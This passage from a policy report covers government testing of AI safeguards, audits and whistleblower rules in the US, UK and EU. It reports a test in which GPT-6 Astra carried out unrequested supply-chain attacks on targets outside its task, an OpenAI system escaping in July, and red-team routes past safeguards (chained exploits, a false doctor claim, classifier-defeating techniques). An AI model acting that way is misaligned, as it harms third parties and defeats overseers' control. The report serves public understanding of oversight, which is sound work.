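State officials could also order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Cal OES would then have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to a public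 inquiry into why a mitigation failed, but the investigation would happen only after a shutdown order. An attack like this one, which was over before anyone in government heard of it, would probably not lead to such an order.

*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) carries the governor's summary of the recommendations. Its passage on incidents does not specify what a developer would have to write about the mitigation that failed. California could therefore get more reports, faster, that still contain only a date and a short description. Requiring a root-cause analysis, as the Code does, would fix that.

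The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December. If they miss his deadline, the task passes to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

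## What government testing shows about safeguards

Government testers look for weak safeguards before an incident exposes them, usually before the developer releases the model. They often work with versions the public never sees, but they depend on developers for access and publish only part of what they find.

### How testing by agreement works

The US government's AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to ANSI (2024), the American standards organisation, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release and work with the companies on research into evaluating and mitigating risks. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British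 counterpart, UK AISI.

The Trump administration later renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and renegotiated the agreements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the renegotiated terms reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson called the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

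A test under these agreements goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model, frequently in a version with reduced or removed safeguards.
2. Evaluators from CAISI, and sometimes from other agencies, test it. The agreements allow them to do so in classified environments.
3. The evaluators give feedback, partly through a task force of national security specialists from across the government.
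4. The developer decides what to change and whether to release the model.

Classified environments are important for some tests because the correct answers are secret. An evaluator judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon would work has to know what would work, and can't type that knowledge into a company's ordinary chat window.

These arrangements are voluntary, and no federal law requires developers to act on the feedback. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

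According to the announcement, the reason for removing safeguards is to evaluate national security "capabilities and risks" thoroughly. Many of the 40 evaluations may therefore have measured what models can do without testing the safeguards that customers would encounter. The public total does not separate capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations.

### What a tester can learn

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests for bad behaviour such as lying or doing unassigned things, and assessments of a company's safety protocols. A safeguard test differs from these because it measures how much of the model's ability someone trying to misuse it can still use.

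Testers with access to a version of a model without safeguards can measure how much each layer of safeguards contributes, which a system card usually doesn't show. Suppose they put the same 200 dangerous biology requests to three versions of the model. The version without safeguards gives useful help on 150 requests, the version with trained refusals on 30, and the full system, which adds classifiers, on 3. The refusals stopped 120 requests, and the classifiers stopped 27 of the remaining 30.

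That calculation has two weak points. The classifiers might have caught most of the 120 on their own, so the two layers may overlap heavily. A developer may also make the first version by training the finished model to stop refusing, and some of the gap could then come from damage that this training did to the model's other abilities.

Even when every attack in a test fails, similar attacks may still succeed occasionally. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 failures in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that this kind of attack works less than about 1% of the time. Real attackers also invent kinds of attack that the testers did not try, and the calculation does not cover those.

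Outside evaluators are cautious about their results for similar reasons. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results vary more for a system that acts by itself than for a single model, and more still for several systems acting together.

In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, illustrated a weakness of older testing methods with an agent that books a flight. Those methods would check only whether the agent had made the right booking. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way, and the evaluator would see the mistake only by reading every step.

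Like other tests run from outside the company, these do not show how the developer trained the model to refuse. A tester can find that a model keeps refusing when a request is rephrased but complies when the user claims to be a doctor, and can guess that the training examples included many rephrased requests and few such claims. The developer could quickly confirm this. Unless it does, the tester knows where the safeguard is weak but not why, and can't say whether the next model will have the same weakness.

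### What developers handed over in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each described their joint work. These accounts are the best public record of developers giving testers more than a model to attack. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* places the work under the AI Action Plan, which has CAISI help protect companies from security risks, including malicious hackers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to enter into agreements with these government bodies.

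OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser and other software for its user. The centre's engineers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, as CyberScoop also reported. They combined these with a way of misleading the model and got past the product's protections in about half of their attempts. OpenAI had thought the flaws were harmless because its other defences would prevent anyone from exploiting them. It fixed them within one business day of being told about them.

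The British work went further into the safeguards. UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI gave its testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
- versions of its models that would not refuse;
- its internal guidance on what the safeguards should block;
- the written reasoning of the monitor, a model that judges whether a conversation is dangerous.

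UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and further training its classifiers on particular weaknesses.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifier system, from a model with no protection to one with full protection, along with documentation and the classifiers' scores. The scores let testers see how close an attack came to being blocked, which ordinary users cannot see. If a classifier blocks messages that score above 0.5, attacks that score 0.49 and 0.02 both get through. A lower threshold would block the attack that scored 0.49. The score of 0.02 means that the classifier does not recognise that kind of request, so the developer has to retrain it or change how it works. The testers found one technique that defeated the protections across many different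 requests, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the system instead of fixing only that flaw.

In both cases the testers learned the rules the safeguards enforce, how the layers fit together, and how the classifiers scored particular messages. That was enough to find faults and suggest repairs, though it was not a full account of the training. The public learned even less: that OpenAI retrained some classifiers because of British findings, but not what it added to the training data or how much the classifiers improved.

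The companies chose what to disclose, and a story about a flaw fixed in a day reflects well on everyone involved. They would be much less likely to report a weakness that they couldn't fix or decided was too expensive to fix. Still, the cases show that a developer can share a safeguard's internal details with a government body and benefit from it, which weakens the argument that such details can never leave the company.

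### British tests in 2026

By May 2026, UK AISI was the only public body in Europe that had been able to test Claude Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mythos is the Anthropic model that set off that spring's cybersecurity debate. The institute's published work on Mythos concentrated on how well the model could carry out cyberattacks.

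That result measures capability. A strong score means the safeguards have a lot to hold back, but it does not show how well they do so. Anthropic's main visible mitigation was to restrict Mythos to selected technology and cybersecurity companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. Outsiders could see this restriction without a test, but they could not check how carefully each partner controlled its own access.

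On 28 September the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and gave Astra tasks in a fully simulated environment. According to The Next Web, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack compromises software that other people then install. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets lay outside the task.

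The test measured Astra's behaviour with the classifiers off, when the main restraint was its training to stay within its instructions. That training was not enough in more than a quarter of runs. The test could not show whether the classifiers would have stopped the attacks.

The comparison with Sol doesn't show whether Astra was more inclined to exceed its instructions or only better at hacking, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would have completed attacks in 6.3% and 29.1% of runs. Astra could also have tried much more often than Sol. A developer would respond differently to each case. In the first, its training against overreach would have stayed about as good as before while attacks became more likely to succeed. In the second, the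 training would have got worse. Counts of attempts as well as completions would distinguish the two cases.

| Test | What the result is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Safeguards around a product | Which other routes past the protections remain |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Safeguards, layer by layer | How much the retrained classifiers improved |
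| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Safeguards, with classifier scores | How the redesigned system was trained |
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Capability | How well any safeguard holds the capability back |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Behaviour without cyber classifiers | What the classifiers would have stopped, and why the model overreached |

The institutes' published results from 2026 cover safeguards less than those from 2025. The institutes may have run just as many safeguard tests in private. A capability score is less useful to attackers than an account of where a safeguard breaks, so one would expect published results to lean towards capability and behaviour.

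### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 adds a second arrangement to CAISI's agreements. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two parts of the order relate to testing.

Under the first, agencies must build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the second, agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help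 choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The testing described in the order measures only hacking ability, to decide which models deserve early attention. The section on testing does not mention safeguards or mitigations, so models that were equally good at hacking would get the same designation regardless of how well they refused harmful requests.

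The government could still learn about safety methods through the framework. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). Good answers would tell officials more about how a developer built its mitigations than SB 53 requires it to write down. Those answers could stay private, because the order does not require the agencies to publish the framework, the results or the names of participants.

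The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and observers expected the framework to be made public, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

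What the public knows of the contents comes from people who attended meetings or heard about them. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), has these main points:

- The framework covers only closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, that are state of the art and pose national security risks. It doesn't define either condition clearly.
- During the 30-day review, models would sit in high-security storage, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
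- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.
- The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

A model tested 30 days before release would have nearly finished refusals and classifiers, so testers would be examining the safeguards customers will get. But that is late to discover that a safety method doesn't work. A developer can adjust a classifier's threshold in 30 days, while redoing a model's safety training would probably delay the launch.

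Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that challenges what it sees as abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that the group agrees the government should test frontier models rigorously. It objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation and out of public view.

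The order's text contradicts part of that claim, because it rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. It is less clear what happens in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and asks Congress to consider how such steps affect companies' compliance. Companies that saw this happen may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

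The government's first response to the request was 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In a sardonic post, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two White House officials who had joined the conversation. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the government declined to produce those as well, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

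The refusal came with an index that describes each document, and the index is the most informative thing the lawsuit has produced. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. The framework is a seven-page Word file dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

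So the arrangement was in use, partly before the framework was finished. Seven pages would also leave little room to cover safeguard testing, since the order calls for the framework to address confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and partners. The White House had not published the text by 6 November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether it may keep the text secret. The government's main argument for secrecy is that disclosure could gravely damage national security. That is easier to accept for the hacking threshold, which a foreign developer could use to see how its own models compare, than for rules on who may log in to a test machine.

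The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This criticism would hold even if the framework became public. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, should assess the evaluations, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Under its plan, the benchmark would stay secret, and more people with the right clearances would check it.

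### Who runs the American centre

The order gives CAISI a small role. Its parent institute is one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult, and the NSA has the power to decide. Over the same months, CAISI lost much of its standing.

AP reported on 8 November that the centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

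Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a more formal arrangement in October, in which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. These accounts all come from unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

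Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. But the end of publication matters more than who receives the reports to outsiders who want to know how well safeguards work. When the centre published its findings, readers could compare them with a developer's system card. A private report can still lead a developer to repair a classifier, but outsiders won't learn about the flaw.

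Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testers can use classified knowledge that private evaluators mostly lack. They also don't rely on the developer's fees, although they still need its permission.

### The EU's search for access

In spring 2026, the European Union had a law about frontier models but no model to test. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and the Commission welcomed the offer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos but had not reached the point of discussing access. He did not directly answer when asked whether the Commission had requested access.

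The Commission had little leverage over developers until 2 August, when it could start enforcing the Act. Its power to evaluate models lets it require access from developers, but does not provide a secure place to work or evaluators who can find subtle flaws.

In May, Regnier could not say which body would receive OpenAI's model, though he named the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the Commission department that oversees the AI Office as candidates. When Politico asked how the Commission would keep such a model from falling into the wrong hands, he gave no details. The Decoder treats this as a question about the Commission's readiness, which became more pressing in July, when an OpenAI system escaped from the company. The most informative tests use a model with its safeguards removed, so a regulator that runs them has to contain the same kind of system that escaped.

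## Independent auditors and evaluators inside companies

Government testers examine a model, while auditors use a company's logs, internal test results and meeting records to check whether its staff did what its published documents promise. Until now, developers have mostly judged their own compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees it as part of a broader shift away from relying only on what developers write about themselves.

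### What an auditor can add

Readers of a framework that promises classifiers and a committee review for risky models have to trust that the company did both. An auditor can ask for the test scores, the date engineers switched on the classifiers and the committee's minutes, and then sign a statement on whether the company kept its promises.

Internal records would also help settle disputes such as whether OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, as California claims. An auditor with the monitoring logs could compare each alert with what staff did about it, though a yearly audit might come too late to prevent an attack.

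A check of this kind covers the company's process. It shows that the classifiers exist and that the committee met, but not how the developer trained the classifiers or whether a better method was available. An evaluator who tests the model itself can measure how well the classifiers work, but judging the safety method also requires studying the training data and procedure.

The main written arrangements differ in how much they require and what they make public.

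| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | From when | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | The developer's summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors must register, but developers need not hire one | 1 January 2029 | A list of auditors and their procedures |
| California, SB 813 | No | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The criteria for expert auditors |
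| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | July 2025 | Whatever outside evaluators publish |
| White House Accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 | No promise to publish findings |

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois SB 315 gives a company 90 days to comply if it first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the start date. The company chooses its auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore probably qualify by hiring such experts as contractors. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

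The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Most of these requirements concern process, and a developer with a vague framework will have an easier audit because the auditor has little to measure the developer's decisions against.

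The ban on false statements could lead an auditor to investigate further. If a developer writes that a new training technique made its model much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is misleading. Doing that properly would require the test results and probably some of the training records. The law doesn't specify how far the auditor must go, so one audit firm might examine the training while another accepts a manager's explanation.

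The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
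- the lead auditor's signature.

An audit's methodology could help a reader judge how well its verdict is supported. An auditor who only interviewed managers and read policies has much weaker grounds for a favourable verdict than one who also read test logs.

The developer must publish the report, with a high-level summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. The usual redaction rules apply, including the one on trade secrets, so the developer may well redact any account of a safety method. The audit clause sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

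The state gets the redacted copy too, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might obtain one anyway, since they exempted unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full report while it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward, which means the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit.

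### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

SB 53 does not require audits, but on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who carry them out.

AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The definition, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers any audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of a developer's SB 53 framework appears to qualify.

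The law's rules on independence are more detailed than Illinois's. Auditors may not assess work that they designed or carried out for the company. A firm may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them seek one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

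Registered auditors must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards. They must also document the basis for their results and, where appropriate, suggest technical or other measures to fix each fault. If an auditor finds that a classifier misses requests in certain languages, they might recommend retraining it on those languages, and the report would then contain some information about the safety method. Auditors must also list material gaps in the evidence or access they received, and keep the supporting documents for ten years.

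All of this goes to the company that hired the auditor, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The public can read an auditor's standard operating procedure in the registry, with trade secrets removed, but not the auditor's findings.

SB 813 is meant to identify auditors with particular expertise, called independent verification organisations (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating these organisations by the day Illinois's audits begin. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. They must be able to assess the risks of a model in operation, so they are likely to examine how the model behaves as well as company paperwork. The law does not require them to examine training.

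Once designated, these organisations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their own standards, methods and funding. They do not have to report what they found at any company, and no developer has to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called this a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

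An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The certifying body could also have withdrawn certification from a model that fell short. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Developers now have less to gain from an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

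### The EU's outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice largely leaves developers to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. According to the text from the Future of Life Institute, signatories do this at least once a year and record any failures to follow them. Their boards should receive internal assurance that risk management is adequate, plus external assurance "as appropriate".

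The Code is more demanding about outside tests of models. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

1. the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
2. that version's written reasoning, if available;
3. the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, with its reasoning if available.

Evaluators can estimate how much the mitigations reduce the dangerous help a model gives by comparing versions with more and fewer mitigations, as the British and American institutes could. The Code does not entitle them to see the training data or the rewards, so they can measure the safeguards' effect but not examine how the developer built them. A developer need not give evaluators access to these versions if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

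Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, who must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Signatories may not train a model on an evaluator's test runs without permission, which keeps later tests meaningful.

Evaluators have more control over publication than Illinois auditors do. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow conditions such as not misusing customers' data. A developer's disclosure procedure may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

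The Code also provides for outside evaluations as part of the risk assessment in the Model Report. The developer must tell the AI Office what access and resources those evaluators had, or have the evaluators report this directly. The office can then give less weight to a reassuring result from an evaluator who had, for example, two days with the finished model.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

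On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

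1. set up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, including to stop them from hacking other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal and external checkers.

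To judge whether detection is operating as intended, an auditor would have to test it, not just confirm that a committee met. But each company decides what detection is intended to do. If a company builds a monitor to catch 80% of escape attempts and the monitor does so, it is operating as intended, even if 80% is far too low. The commitment also does not require the auditor to examine how the company trained the monitor.

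The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing them. A board could well act on a critical report, but the public would have no way of knowing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or single test method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the audits and reviews should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended.

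Two of the signatories had already promised to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, and Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it. The pledges do not show that any evaluator has started work or what one may publish.

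An outside evaluator embedded in a company could get a better view of its safety methods than a yearly audit would give. Someone who works alongside a safety team for months could watch it choose refusal examples, reject a classifier that blocks too many biology students and decide to release the model anyway. How useful this is to the public depends on the terms of the evaluator's access. An evaluator who can read training records but needs the company's consent to publish might improve the company's decisions without telling outsiders anything. A long stay could also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise colleagues.

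### Pay, standards and secrecy

The most obvious objection to these arrangements is that the company usually pays the auditor. Illinois's law and SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the result, which prevents the crudest form of influence. But neither has the state choose or pay the auditor. The auditor still wants next year's contract, and a developer that dislikes one firm's findings can hire another. The report Illinois requires must disclose conflicts of interest, which may help readers notice a firm that depends heavily on one client.

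Evaluators who refuse payment still need resources. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running its models. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but an evaluator who relies on a developer's model to read thousands of agents' messages could miss problems that the model tends to miss.

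Auditors also have few standards to apply. AB 1405 directs them to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Suppose a company promises in its framework to test safeguards against expert attackers before release, then spends ten hours on it. One auditor could find that the company complied, while another could call ten hours a token effort. Both could cite good auditing practice, because it covers how to gather evidence but doesn't set how many hours of testing are enough.

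California's approach is to develop standards through working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The accord's signatories also plan to meet to agree on best practices. Companies know the most about what works, but they also have an interest in setting standards they already meet. Starting audits before the standards are settled would let auditors find out which promises are too vague to check, and waiting could delay audits for years.

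Secrecy is harder to resolve. An auditor may need to see a classifier's blocking threshold or the prompts that defeat it, and publishing either would help attackers. Auditors therefore get this access on condition of confidentiality, and their signed verdict is more credible than a company's own assurance because they have seen the evidence. But Illinois lets a developer restrict the auditor's notes and then redact the report, so readers may have to accept the verdict without seeing the reasons for it. The Code's evaluators can publish far more freely, but they have no right to see the company's training records.

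## What employees can disclose and how the law protects them

Auditors work for a limited time, mostly from a company's records, while employees are there every day and can see whether the safeguards in the published documents are running. Filings don't prove that a company used the mitigations it describes. If a developer writes in its transparency report that classifiers screen every conversation about pathogens, but engineers switched them off for a large customer, those engineers would know something that readers couldn't learn from the report.

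### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code. They mainly protect "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds it unclear whom this includes. The definition could cover everyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk.

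The Labor Code's definition of these incidents slightly favours the broader reading. As quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, it includes theft of weights that damages only property, while the definition for developers' own incident reports requires death or injury. But a company could argue that an engineer who writes the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests is building the product, and that other people manage the risk. The engineer might learn which reading is right only after losing the job and suing.

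An older law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees. It forbids employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. Because SB 53 made it illegal to break its disclosure rules, Section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of them. Only covered employees are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

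Neither protection covers contractors. An earlier version of SB 53 included them, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Excluding contractors matters especially for AI safeguards, because developers often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety. LawAI points out that the firms that do these evaluations also lack protection from retaliation, though a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of dangers that break no law.

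### What they can report, and to whom

Under section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee can report two things: that what the developer is doing creates a catastrophic risk serious enough to be a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" this and does not have to be right. The protected recipients are:

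- the Attorney General, including through an existing whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The first ground is hard to use because few engineers could estimate whether a danger would reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify under a literal reading of the law.

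The July attack on Hugging Face shows how this could discourage a warning. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who had spotted the weakness in the test environment before the attack and told the government. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed reason to fear a catastrophe, and the attack was far from catastrophic.

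Reporting a violation is easier, because the employee can compare what the company wrote with what it did. LawAI argues that employees can for the first time correct a company's statements about its safety framework, although only by reporting to the authorities. Employees can also report that the company failed to file an incident report, which the public cannot find out.

These rules give little protection to an employee who wants to explain a safety method to outsiders. No state law requires developers to publish their safety methods, so withholding one is not a violation the employee could report unless it makes a published statement misleading.

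### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who reported the concern. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A director who has received a report about a disabled safeguard therefore can't later claim that nobody raised the problem.

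An employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. LawAI explains that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, be identified and have no claim under this section if the company punished them. The law doesn't expressly bar a company from trying to work out who wrote a report, which would not be hard if only a dozen people knew about a setting.

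LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality in the channels outside the company. One of these is the Attorney General's hotline, but according to the Assembly committee's account of existing law, officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review of a call.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees. Given these provisions, Tech Policy Press is too harsh in complaining that SB 53 lacks a proper set of remedies. But the state's own penalty,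 which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation, is trivial for a large developer.

### The European channel

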